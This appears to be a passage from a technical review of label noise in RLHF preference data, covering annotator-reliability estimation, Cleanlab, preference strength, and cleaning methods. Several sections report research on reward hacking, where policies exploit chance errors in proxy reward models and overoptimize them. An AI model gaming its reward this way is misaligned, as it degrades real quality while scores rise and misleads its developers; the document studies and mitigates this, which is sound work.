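Two annotators who disagree provide no evidence about which of them is less reliable. With three, a team can work it out. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the agreement a₁₂ between annotators with accuracies p₁ and p₂ satisfies:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three annotators give three such equations with three unknowns. Suppose the first and second agree on 74 percent of pairs, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first annotator is right 90 percent of the time. The second is right 80 percent of the time, and the third 70 percent.

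Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a more general version that allows ties and lets each annotator label only some of the pairs:

1. Start from a guess at the true preference for each pair, such as the majority vote.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they answer "A", "B" or "tie" when the true preference is A, B or a tie.
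3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true preference, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

An annotator's reliability is their average rate of correct answers across the three true preferences. The team can then estimate the noise in its original labels as the average probability that a label differs from the true preference.

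Collecting three labels per pair triples the cost of annotation, though a random sample of pairs is enough for an estimate. The extra labels also improve accuracy. If three independent annotators are each right 85 percent of the time, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. But the calculation again assumes one true preference per pair and independent errors. If most annotators share a bias, they get high reliability estimates, and an annotator without the bias gets a low one. Huang and colleagues also argue that annotators who get many ambiguous pairs won't be unfairly penalized, but their equations have no term for the difficulty of a pair, so this protection can only be partial.

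Asking a language model to judge the same pair several times is cheaper and helps find close pairs, but it does not show how often people mislabelled them. Yeh and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4, asked repeatedly to choose between two similar responses, picked each about half the time.

### Disagreement with a trained model

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so teams often use a model as the second opinion. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021 and which the open-source library Cleanlab implements. In its basic form it works as follows:

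1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four of them and use it to predict the labels of the fifth. Repeat until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each label, take all the items that carry it and average the probability that the classifier gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Flag an item when the predicted probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold.

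For example, suppose the items labelled "bad" have an average predicted probability of 0.6 for "bad". An item labelled "good" is then suspect if the classifier gives "bad" a probability of 0.65, but not 0.55. Using a separate threshold for each label adjusts for a classifier that is generally more confident about one label than the other.

The method requires five training runs and no new human labels. But because the classifier learns from the labels it checks, it can learn a consistent bias and leave the biased labels unflagged. A weak classifier will also flag correct labels that it failed to predict. The method also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, but in preference data, errors are far more common on close pairs than on clear ones.

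*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* applied Cleanlab to five public datasets in 2026:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HH | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
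| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These figures describe single responses, not the share of comparisons that are wrong. The paper defines a sample as a prompt with one response, and its reward models learn to predict a score for that response alone. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have such scores, for helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm respectively, but HH has only comparisons. Shen and colleagues report that the four datasets they studied, including HH, have 30,000 to 200,000 examples each, so the 321,600 samples are very probably 160,800 pairs split into single responses, with one labelled good and the other bad.

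If so, we cannot tell how many HH pairs Cleanlab flagged. The 125,334 flagged responses could belong to as few as 62,667 pairs (39 percent) or as many as 125,334 (78 percent).

Classifying the two responses in a pair separately also makes some correct labels look wrong. If annotators always choose the better of two randomly drawn responses, mediocre responses sometimes win and good ones sometimes lose. The ideal classifier of single responses can only estimate the share of other responses that each one would beat. The threshold for both labels is then two thirds, and the procedure above flags every chosen response from the bottom third in quality and every rejected response from the top third. This amounts to one response in nine, or 11 percent, even though every comparison is correct.

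The estimate can be much worse on real data, because a classifier with no useful signal flags close to half of the items. The 47.77 percent figure for SHP is about what such a classifier would produce. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many chosen responses in HH are harmful, which suggests that the estimate for HH is also too high. A good classifier of single responses would flag many of these even where the rejected response was worse.

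The paper gives too little detail to settle the matter. Appendix C.2 names Cleanlab but not the classifier, its inputs or the settings used for the estimates. For the training experiments, the paper describes converting the graded scores of the first three datasets into two labels, but the main text puts the cut-off at the mean and the appendix puts it at the median. The paper describes no conversion for HH or SHP.

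The low estimates need as much care as the high ones, because a low figure only means that a classifier could predict the labels. A language model that always favours long answers would produce very predictable labels, and Cleanlab would flag few of them. The paper nevertheless uses the low estimates to justify treating HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as reliable ground truth.

A team can test a high noise estimate by measuring a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. If 39 percent of the comparisons in HH were mislabeled at random, no reward model could match more than about 61 percent of the held-out labels. Higher accuracy would mean that the estimate is too high or that the errors follow a pattern the reward model has learned.

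### Preference strength

Wang and colleagues compare whole pairs instead of single responses. They trained ten reward models on the same HH pairs, each in a different random order. For each pair i and reward model m, the score gap is:

dᵢₘ = rₘ(chosen response) − rₘ(rejected response)

The average of the ten gaps is the pair's preference strength, and their standard deviation measures how much the gap varies between models. A negative average means that the models, on average, score the response the annotator rejected higher than the one the annotator chose.

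| Prompt | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Probability of the recorded label at the mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.3% |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | 50% |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 99.99% |

The two responses about running were nearly identical questions back to the user, and each of the ten models gave them similar scores. Across the training set, the standard deviation across models was lowest in the middle of the range and rose at both ends. An ambiguous pair therefore typically has a mean near zero and a small standard deviation, while a large standard deviation more often marks a pair with a large gap in either direction.

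The mean preference strength was below zero for about 25 percent of the HH training pairs. To check whether such pairs were mislabeled, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest preference strength, compared with 54.4 percent of pairs near zero and 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest. Reward models trained only on the lowest fifth of the training data by preference strength did worse than guessing, and flipping those labels improved the models.

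This is good evidence that preference strength puts pairs in a useful order, but weaker evidence that a quarter of the labels are wrong. A pair that records a minority's sincere preference also gets a negative mean gap, and training on many such pairs also teaches a model to contradict the majority. GPT-4 may share some of the annotators' biases. The estimate could also be too low, because all ten models had trained on the labels they scored and may have memorized some errors, giving them positive gaps. A team can reduce this problem by scoring each pair only with models that did not train on it, as in confident learning.

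This method trains ten models, so it takes more compute than confident learning with five parts. The models differ only in training order, which limits their independence. If the labels consistently favor longer responses, all ten models will show that preference as a strong and consistent gap.

### Comparing datasets by adding noise

Shen and colleagues propose three measurements for comparing whole datasets. They tested these on HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of votes from the chatbot site LMSYS, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

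The first measurement is scale, the accuracy gained each time the dataset doubles. PKU-SafeRLHF gained most, at 2.4 to 4.7 percent per doubling. More data did not always help on RewardBench, an outside test of reward models, where training on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF could give better results than training on 140,000 from HH. Shen and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers report how much the full dataset adds over a tenth or a quarter of it.

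To test the effect of noise, researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs and measure how much accuracy remains. These artificial flips come on top of the errors already in the data. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random and the experimenter flips a further random share f, the share of wrong labels becomes e + f − 2ef. With f = 0.3, a dataset starting with 10 percent errors ends at 34 percent, and one starting with 25 percent ends at 40 percent. The noisier dataset is closer to 50 percent, where the labels carry no information, so it should lose accuracy sooner.

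Flipping labels reduced accuracy most on HH for three of the four models tested. The drop was largest for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, it kept 78.9 percent of its peak accuracy on HH, compared with 84.9 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF and over 93 percent on the other two datasets. But the chat version of the same model kept 92.7 percent on HH, slightly more than on LMSYS and PKU-SafeRLHF. Developers had trained that version partly on HH, so it may have already learned those preferences. Because this measure changes so much with the starting model, it can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong.

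Accuracy is also a poor measure of noise because it only records which response scores higher. With up to about 30 or 40 percent of labels flipped, the reward models still mostly ranked the responses correctly, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50 percent. The predictions for HH and LMSYS moved fastest, which Shen and colleagues suggest could mean more noise in the original HH labels. But LMSYS was among the most robust datasets by accuracy, so the two measures conflict for that dataset.

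The third measurement is information content, based on how similar the two responses in a pair are. A language model converts each response into a vector, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is close to 1 when the texts are alike. HH had many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback. This may also explain the low agreement on HH, because people disagree more when the responses are close in quality. Training on the less similar pairs helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

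### Calibrating the estimate with trusted labels

When the error rate differs from one item to the next, noisy labels alone are generally not enough to determine it, as Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM*. This limits all methods that use only the existing labels. Suppose 70 percent of the labels on a certain kind of response are positive. Everyone might judge such responses good, with 30 percent of the labels being mistakes, or there might be no mistakes and 30 percent of people might dislike them. Both explanations predict the same data. The Cleanlab estimates, which come from another paper with Licheng Pan as first author, used no trusted labels.

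CleanRM addresses this by adding a small set of trusted labels from experts or repeated annotation. A model estimates two error rates for each response, one for good responses marked bad and one for the reverse, and uses them to correct the noisy labels. Training adjusts these rates to bring the corrected labels close to the trusted labels of responses with similar content. Like the Cleanlab estimates, this method works on single responses, so a team with comparison data would have to adapt it.

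Trusted labels also define what counts as an error, and that definition is partly a choice. In one of CleanRM's examples, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. The paper stipulates that the true preference is for practical help, so a label favouring sympathy counts as noise. A developer of a counselling model might instead treat sympathy as the true preference.

A simpler calibration is to sort the pairs themselves into groups by preference strength, have trusted annotators relabel a random sample from each group, and weight the error rates by group size. Suppose 25 percent of pairs have a negative mean gap. Trusted annotators check 300 pairs from that group and 300 from the rest, and find errors in 60 percent and 8 percent of them, respectively. The estimated error rate for the dataset is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.08, or 21 percent, with a margin of about 3 points.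 The team can also use these labels to estimate the effect of a filter. Deleting every pair with a negative gap would remove two good pairs for every three bad ones and leave an error rate of 8 percent in the remainder.

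## What label noise does to exploitation

Random label errors affect a reward model in two ways. They shrink the differences between its scores, which is fairly harmless on its own, and they cause it to give some poor responses high scores by chance. A policy optimized against the reward model will tend to produce those responses.

### Shrinking score gaps

Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B, and suppose each label then flips with probability ε, whatever the pair. The probability that the dataset records A as preferred is:

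p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

This rearranges to p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so flipping multiplies every pair's distance from 50 percent by the same factor, which is one half for ε = 0.25.

The effect on reward scores is less even:

| True score gap | Preference for A | Recorded preference, 25% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.98 |
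| 5 | 99% | 75% | 1.08 |

About a quarter of the recorded labels are wrong, however clear the choice. This noise halves small reward gaps between answers and prevents any fitted gap from exceeding log 3, or 1.10. A reward model trained on such labels therefore penalizes a dangerous answer only slightly more than a merely bad one.

With unlimited data, the better response in each pair would still win more than half of its comparisons despite label noise. If every response were also compared against a similar range of responses, the ranking would stay the same, and best-of-n would choose the same responses as it would without noise. Under a KL penalty, smaller score gaps keep the policy closer to the reference model, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling β.

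Real datasets are limited, and there the flips cost more. For a pair close to a tie, a label's signal about the gap shrinks by 1 − 2ε while its randomness stays the same. The information in a label depends on the square of the signal, so each label keeps (1 − 2ε)² of its information. To measure the gap as precisely as before, a developer needs more pairs:

| Labels flipped | Information left per label | Pairs needed for the same precision |
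|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 25% | 4 times |
| 30% | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 4% | 25 times |
| 45% | 1% | 100 times |

Label noise removes even more information about the size of the gap when one response is clearly better. At a true gap of 3 with 25 percent of labels flipped, each label provides less than 6 percent of the information about the gap's size that it would without noise, although a few labels are still enough to establish which response is better.

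The information lost to flipped labels should matter little when the dataset is large. With 25 percent of labels flipped, 300,000 labels carry about as much information as 75,000 clean ones. In the law that Aouad and colleagues propose, this lowers the data term, √log M, by less than 6 percent. Their run with 33.6 percent of labels altered also followed the same kind of curve as the noiseless runs. Some experiments with flipped labels find much larger losses, and chance errors on rare responses are a likely reason.

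### How poor responses win by chance

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyse a case with only three possible responses. Response A is good and appears in many comparisons, while response C is poor and may appear in only one. If A's true reward is one point higher, the Bradley–Terry model gives C a 27 percent chance of beating A, even with no added label flips. If C wins its only comparison, no other label contradicts the result, and training raises C's score relative to A's.

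They call this Type I reward hacking, in which a poor response with few comparisons looks better than it is. They prove that when true rewards lie between 0 and 1, DPO and several related methods can lose more than 0.15 in expected reward this way. Such a loss has a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10 percent. The result holds for datasets of any size, because C can be so rare that even a huge dataset contains only about one comparison of it.

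Flipped labels raise the odds. With 25 percent flips, C's chance of winning goes from 27 to 38 percent. That may look like a modest change, but a policy chooses among a great many kinds of response and needs only one that the reward model overrates. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of poor response, each one point worse than the good responses it meets:

| Comparisons of each kind | Result by chance | Kinds affected, no flips | Kinds affected, 25% flips |
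|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wins | 269 | 384 |
| 3 | Wins all 3 | 19 | 57 |
| 10 | Wins 8 or more | 0.7 | 9 |

Without flipped labels, ten comparisons of each kind nearly eliminate the problem. With them, about nine kinds still look clearly better than the good responses. These counts are only an illustration, since a real reward model applies what it learns from one response to similar ones, which can correct a chance error or spread it.

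The opposite error, Type II reward hacking, occurs when a good but rare response loses its few comparisons by chance and training makes the policy avoid it. In one of Rashidinejad and Tian's cases, the starting model is already the best policy available, so gold reward is highest at a KL divergence of 0. Training lowers the model's expected reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10 percent. A safety-trained model that already handles a rare subject with care could lose that ability because of a few unlucky labels.

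Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to limit exploitation, but the penalty measures distance from the starting policy, not from the responses that annotators compared. In Rashidinejad and Tian's illustration of the first error, the starting policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time. The policies in the proof can make no response more than e times as likely as another, so their KL divergence from this starting policy is at most about 0.12 nats. The failure can occur even within that small distance.

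The result is consistent with existing guarantees, which apply when the starting policy wrote the compared responses. Those guarantees don't cover a developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses. A sensible first check is whether the preference data contains the responses that the starting policy commonly writes. The proofs cover methods that train directly on preference pairs, not PPO with a separate reward model, but noisy labels produce chance wins in both cases.

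### Optimizing against flipped labels

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that annotators made mistakes on 5 to 10 percent of comparisons between video game clips. When the researchers added errors to synthetic labels at those rates, agents played most games about as well as before but did clearly worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues added label noise to the 2022 design for measuring overoptimization. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The team then flipped the labels on 25 percent of the pairs to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, using best-of-n up to n = 12,500 and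 PPO for 3,000 steps.

They tested whether an ensemble of reward models is harder to exploit than a single one. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a variance penalty from the average. Suppose all five proxies give a good response 1.0, while four give a bad response 0.5 and one gives it 4.0. The average favours the bad response, which gets 1.2. The other two methods favour the good response, which still gets 1.0, while the bad response gets 0.5 if the lowest score is used and about 0.2 with a variance penalty weighted at 0.5.

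With clean labels, best-of-n did not overoptimize any of the three ways of combining the ensemble's scores. With 25 percent of labels flipped, it overoptimized the average but not the two more cautious combinations. Compared with a single proxy reward model, ensembles raised final gold reward by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones.

PPO exploited the proxies more readily, so the researchers also had to use a KL penalty. A weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization of the cautious ensembles, even with noisy labels, without notably reducing gold reward. Preventing it for a single proxy trained on noisy labels required a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. For the plain average, final gold reward was highest with a weight of 0.01 for clean labels and 0.1 for noisy ones.

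Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed. With flipped labels, the variance between them was much higher from the start. It grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the average, but only about 20 percent with the variance penalty. This is consistent with the policy moving towards responses that some proxies overrated.

An ensemble can detect these errors because they differ from one random seed to the next, but it can't detect a bias that all five proxies share. Random errors may also do less harm in practice, where training for a single pass over the data is common. Each proxy in the experiment made five passes, which gave it more opportunity to memorize flipped labels.

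*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. The paper is mainly about a filtering method that uses two reward models, but an appendix tests ordinary proxies with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained one proxy on clean labels and the other after flipping 30 percent of the labels at random. They then ran PPO against each proxy and used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the gold standard.

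Gold reward rose throughout training with the clean proxy but declined late with the noisy one. The policy trained against the noisy proxy also moved further from its starting point. Its final win rate was 48.7 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for the policy trained against the clean proxy. If the paper calculated these win rates by its general method, in which GPT-4 compares a policy's responses with reference responses, the policy with the lower rate was no better than the references.

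Smaller score gaps alone don't explain the larger KL divergence. They would reduce it, because under a fixed penalty they give a policy less to gain from moving away from its starting point. Chance errors may have given high scores to responses far from that point. Or the training code may have rescaled the rewards, as many PPO implementations do, which would restore the size of the gaps but also enlarge the errors.

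The experiment doesn't show whether noise lowers the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks, because Zhang and colleagues plotted both quantities against training steps, not against each other. Gold reward may have peaked at a lower KL divergence with the noisy proxy, or the noisy run may have followed a similar curve faster and passed a peak that the clean run had yet to reach. It is also unclear whether the "clean" labels came from the gold model or from HH's human annotators, whose own errors would add to the flips.

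### How performance falls as noise rises

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested noise rates from 5 to 50 percent. They trained a 770-million-parameter policy with DPO on summarization and on helpful dialogue. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to supply the correct labels and to measure how often the trained policy's responses beat the starting policy's.

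Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30 percent, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. This is roughly what we would expect, because the number of pairs needed for a given precision rises ever more steeply as noise approaches 50 percent. Training still helped a little at 45 percent noise, but training on completely random labels made the policy worse.

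The researchers compared noise that flips labels uniformly with two kinds that make more errors on pairs of similar quality. At equal rates, all three did about the same harm. This is surprising, since a wrong label on a near-tie ought to matter less. It may be partly because high noise rates require errors on clear pairs too. To reach 40 percent on the dialogue task with Bradley–Terry noise, the researchers had to make the labelling so random that a pair with a gap of 3 points would get the wrong label 23 percent of the time.

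The effect of filtering depended on the kind of noise. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in gold reward helped against noise that falls mainly on close pairs, even when it removed more than half of the data. It did not help against uniform flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The filter also relied on the gold model, which a real developer doesn't have.

In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiment, strengthening the KL penalty did not reduce the harm from noise, and sometimes it lowered the win rate further. Coste and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty did prevent overoptimization. These findings are compatible because a penalty can stop a policy before it reaches a reward model's errors, but it can't restore information that the labels have lost. Gao, Alon and Metzler already used a fairly strong penalty, so lost information was probably their main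 problem. They trained the policy with DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, and measured only the final win rate, so their experiment provides no curve of gold reward against KL divergence.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, give a theoretical account of this tolerance. They study idealized data with two groups of examples that have opposite preferences. If the groups are well separated, the trained policy can tell preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly up to a noise rate ε of one half minus a term of order √(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs. This agrees with the noise arithmetic, since close to the limit the effective amount of data, N(1 − 2ε)², must be at least proportional to log N. When the groups overlap more, the same noise rate requires more data.

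### What benchmark accuracy can hide

Im and Li measure accuracy on new pairs of the same kind as the training pairs, but an optimized policy produces other kinds of responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's responses. A benchmark with a fixed set of responses cannot measure this gap.

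A toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to show how large it can be. A model gives one of three responses:

| Response | Probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy overrates the third response because of a spurious feature, but a few labels that favored it by chance could have the same effect. Among pairs of different responses drawn from the model, the proxy picks the better one 92 percent of the time. Best-of-n at first improves average quality, from 0.74 to 0.84 at n = 4. By n = 100, the rare third response is selected 87 percent of the time, and average quality has fallen to 0.47.

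Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast with real models. Their ordinary reward model, trained on HH, scored 66.5 percent on RewardBench with no labels flipped, 65.8 percent with 20 percent flipped and 64.4 percent with 40 percent flipped. Flipping 40 percent of the labels therefore lowered the benchmark score by only about 2 points, while flipping 30 percent lowered the win rate in the PPO experiment by 26 points. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the paper doesn't give benchmark scores for the exact proxies used in the PPO runs.

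The damage sometimes shows up in accuracy. The same flips lowered accuracy on held-out HH pairs from 68.1 to 60.0 percent. For a reward model trained on Skywork, a carefully curated dataset, the RewardBench score fell from 83.9 to 60.6 percent. RewardBench was least informative for HH, where the score was low before the flips.

Safety accuracy can look especially robust. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, whose annotators mark the strength of a preference on a seven-level scale. The model learns to predict these levels, not only which response won. To test it, the researchers replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn at random. Because three of the seven levels favour the other response, only about 43 percent of the replaced labels change direction:

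| Labels replaced | Labels reversed, approximately | RewardBench safety | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 88.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 87.8% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 48.0% | 53.2% |

Replacing half the labels barely changed the safety score, but that amounts to reversing only about a fifth of them. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal. This is plausible, because as random flips increase, the ranking of clear pairs is the last to change. The base model had also already learned to follow instructions, and that training may have taught it something about which answers are safe. Neither explanation implies that the reward model would withstand optimization, and the researchers did not train a policy against it.

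A second test in the same paper moved labels by one level, up or down with equal probability. Average accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent, even when every label moved. The paper calls these changes "systematic shift noise", but they have no consistent direction, so the test doesn't measure the effect of systematic bias. A shift of one level also can't reverse a preference, since at most it turns a slight preference into a tie.

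Accuracy also ignores the size of a reward model's errors, which matters when a policy is optimized for the highest score. Afsharrad and colleagues report that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model misranked 433 benchmark pairs, by 3.8 points on average, while theirs misranked 282, by 0.5 points on average. But separately trained reward models do not share a scale, so the researchers would have to divide each model's errors by its typical score gap to show that one makes milder mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring a training run by inspecting examples with extreme rewards as well as tracking held-out accuracy. Those examples are likely to include responses that the reward model overrates by chance.

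### From artificial flips to real errors

Most of these experiments used random flips, and none of the policies optimized against a flipped-label reward model had more than about 3 billion parameters. It remains unclear whether larger models resist such errors better or memorize them more easily. Real errors also follow patterns that uniform flips don't reproduce. They cluster on complex and ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out, and some come from the way a dataset defines its labels.

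*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an example of this pattern from PKU-SafeRLHF. A user asks how to conceal a license plate in order to steal gas. The chosen response suggests hiding the plate in the trunk, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would actually help. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of each response in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH. It rated 82.2 percent of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2 percent of the rejected responses in HH safe. Only 16 percent of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and 8 percent of those in HH had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

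Many of the other pairs may still have correct labels, but they don't give the reward model a direct comparison between a safe answer and a dangerous one. Flipping labels at random does not simulate the lack of such comparisons. The percentages depend on the judge. GPT-4o-mini classified only 6.6 percent of HH's chosen responses as unsafe, a far lower share than Chehbouni and colleagues found when they read the harmless part themselves.

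Some evidence comes from real labels. Zhang and colleagues sorted HH pairs by how well a reward model fitted them over several passes, then trained new reward models on different halves of the data. On the harmless part, a policy optimized against the reward model trained on the best-fitted half won 64.3 percent of its comparisons, while one optimized against a reward model trained on the full dataset won 40.3 percent. On the helpful part, the figures were 40.7 and 32.0 percent. This suggests that datasets with real labels also contain pairs that harm the policy. But the best-fitted pairs are also the easiest, so the gain may not come only from removing errors.

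*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) tested methods for cleaning preference data and, for two of them, varied the share of pairs removed. Those two worked best when they removed 20 to 30 percent of pairs. Like Zhang and colleagues' test on HH, the paper evaluated policies at the end of training, so its results don't show how gold reward changes as KL divergence grows.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to measure peak KL before and after cleaning real human data. The evidence that cleaning delays exploitation therefore comes from experiments with artificially flipped labels and from the final performance of trained policies. A direct test would compare reward models trained on the original data, the cleaned data, and a random subset of the original data that is the same size as the cleaned data. It would also need a gold standard independent of the original annotators, because a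 gold model trained on their labels would reproduce some of their errors.

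## Filtering, relabelling and reweighting preference pairs

Once a detector has flagged pairs as probably mislabelled, a team can delete them, flip their labels, pay people to relabel them, or give them less weight in training. The best choice depends mainly on how often the detector is right.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and 25 percent of the labels are wrong. A detector flags 80 percent of the 2,500 wrong pairs and 10 percent of the 7,500 correct ones, for a total of 2,000 + 750 = 2,750. Deleting them leaves 7,250 pairs, of which 500, or 6.9 percent, are wrong. The last column of the table is the number of pairs times (1 − 2ε)², the share of a label's information that remains at error rate ε when the two responses are close in quality.

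| Treatment | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Equivalent number of clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 |
| Delete 2,750 pairs at random | 7,250 | 25% | 1,800 |
| Delete the flagged pairs | 7,250 | 6.9% | 5,400 |
| Flip the flagged labels | 10,000 | 12.5% | 5,600 |
| Have the flagged pairs relabelled without error | 10,000 | 5% | 8,100 |

Flipping does slightly better than deleting here because 73 percent of the flagged labels are wrong. With a weaker detector, deleting does better. If only 60 percent of 2,500 flagged labels and 8 percent of the rest are wrong, deleting gives the equivalent of 5,300 clean pairs and flipping gives 4,600. Relabelling is best in both cases, but in the first it requires 2,750 careful judgements.

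Zhang and colleagues' filtering method comes close to the detector in this example. They randomly flipped 40 percent of the labels in a dataset, trained reward models with the method, and looked at the 40 percent of pairs with the highest loss. Of these, 83 percent had flipped labels, so the method caught 83 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged about 11 percent of the correct pairs. An ordinary reward model caught 78 percent of the errors. Real errors are harder to catch because annotators tend to make them on pairs that are also hard for a model.

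### Flipping or softening pairs with low preference strength

The simplest methods need no new labels. Wang and colleagues rank the pairs in HH by preference strength, the average score gap across ten reward models, and treat the lowest-ranked pairs as mislabelled. Training the final reward model on the modified data brings the total to eleven training runs instead of one.

When they trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the ranking, only the bottom fifth misled the model. The fifth above it taught little, with an accuracy of about 50 percent. However, deletion was not among the versions that the researchers went on to test with a policy. Those used three tools:

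- **Flipping** reverses the label of a pair that the ranking marks as wrong.
- **Label smoothing** keeps the label but treats it as uncertain. With p as the predicted probability of the recorded label, the loss becomes −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p). At α = 0.1 the loss is lowest at a score gap of log 9, or 2.2, whereas the ordinary loss keeps pushing the gap wider.
- **An adaptive margin** asks for a wider gap where preference strength is high. The loss becomes −log sigmoid(gap − m), where m is the pair's preference strength.

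Smoothing with an α below 0.5 limits the damage from a wrong label but does not reverse it, because the model still learns to favour the response the annotator chose. If 73 percent of the flagged labels are wrong, as in the example above, the accurate setting for those pairs is α = 0.73, which teaches the model to favour the other response, but less strongly than flipping the label would.

The margin also reduces the influence of suspect pairs without changing their labels. The pair about studying for a test has a preference strength of −5.86. When the model's reward gap is also −5.86, the gradient is 0.997 with the ordinary loss and 0.5 with the margin. The formula in the paper puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it is a constant and has no effect on training, so in an implementation it has to go inside.

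Wang and colleagues compared flipping, the margin, flipping with the margin, and smoothing with the margin. They smoothed only the pairs with negative preference strength. They measured accuracy on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agreed. The ordinary reward model and the margin-only model scored highest on the original labels, peaking at around 4,500 training steps, but their accuracy fluctuated considerably on the other two sets. The three versions that flipped or smoothed labels were steadier across all three sets. A team that chooses a method by its accuracy on the original labels may therefore pick the model that has best learned the annotators' errors.

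The researchers then trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty. Late in training, KL divergence rose quickly and erratically with the ordinary and margin-only reward models. With the other three, it rose linearly, and the perplexity of the policy's text stayed roughly constant. These three made training more stable, but this doesn't show that they delayed exploitation. Without a plot of gold reward, we can't tell whether their policies could move further from the initial policy before quality fell or only moved more slowly.

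After training, GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' responses. On prompts written to provoke harmful answers, all four versions clearly beat the policy trained against the ordinary reward model. The improvement was smaller on 100 ordinary requests for help. The researchers suggest that the labels on harmful prompts were noisier, so cleaning them had more effect. But the margin-only version also improved without changing any labels, so correcting errors can't be the whole explanation.

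### Keeping only the clearest pairs

A team can also keep only the pairs that have a large score gap and on which the reward models agree. The team then doesn't have to decide which doubtful labels are wrong. But this also removes close pairs, which a reward model needs to learn to tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

The evidence suggests that a team can select too heavily for preference strength. In Wang and colleagues' test, the tenth of pairs with the highest preference strength did not produce the best reward model. The training loss fell rapidly towards zero while the validation loss rose, which they attribute to the model learning superficial patterns. Smoothing the labels helped considerably, and smoothing with a margin worked best. The ten reward models also disagree more about the size of the reward gap on the strongest pairs, so requiring a gap that is both large and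 consistent excludes some of those pairs.

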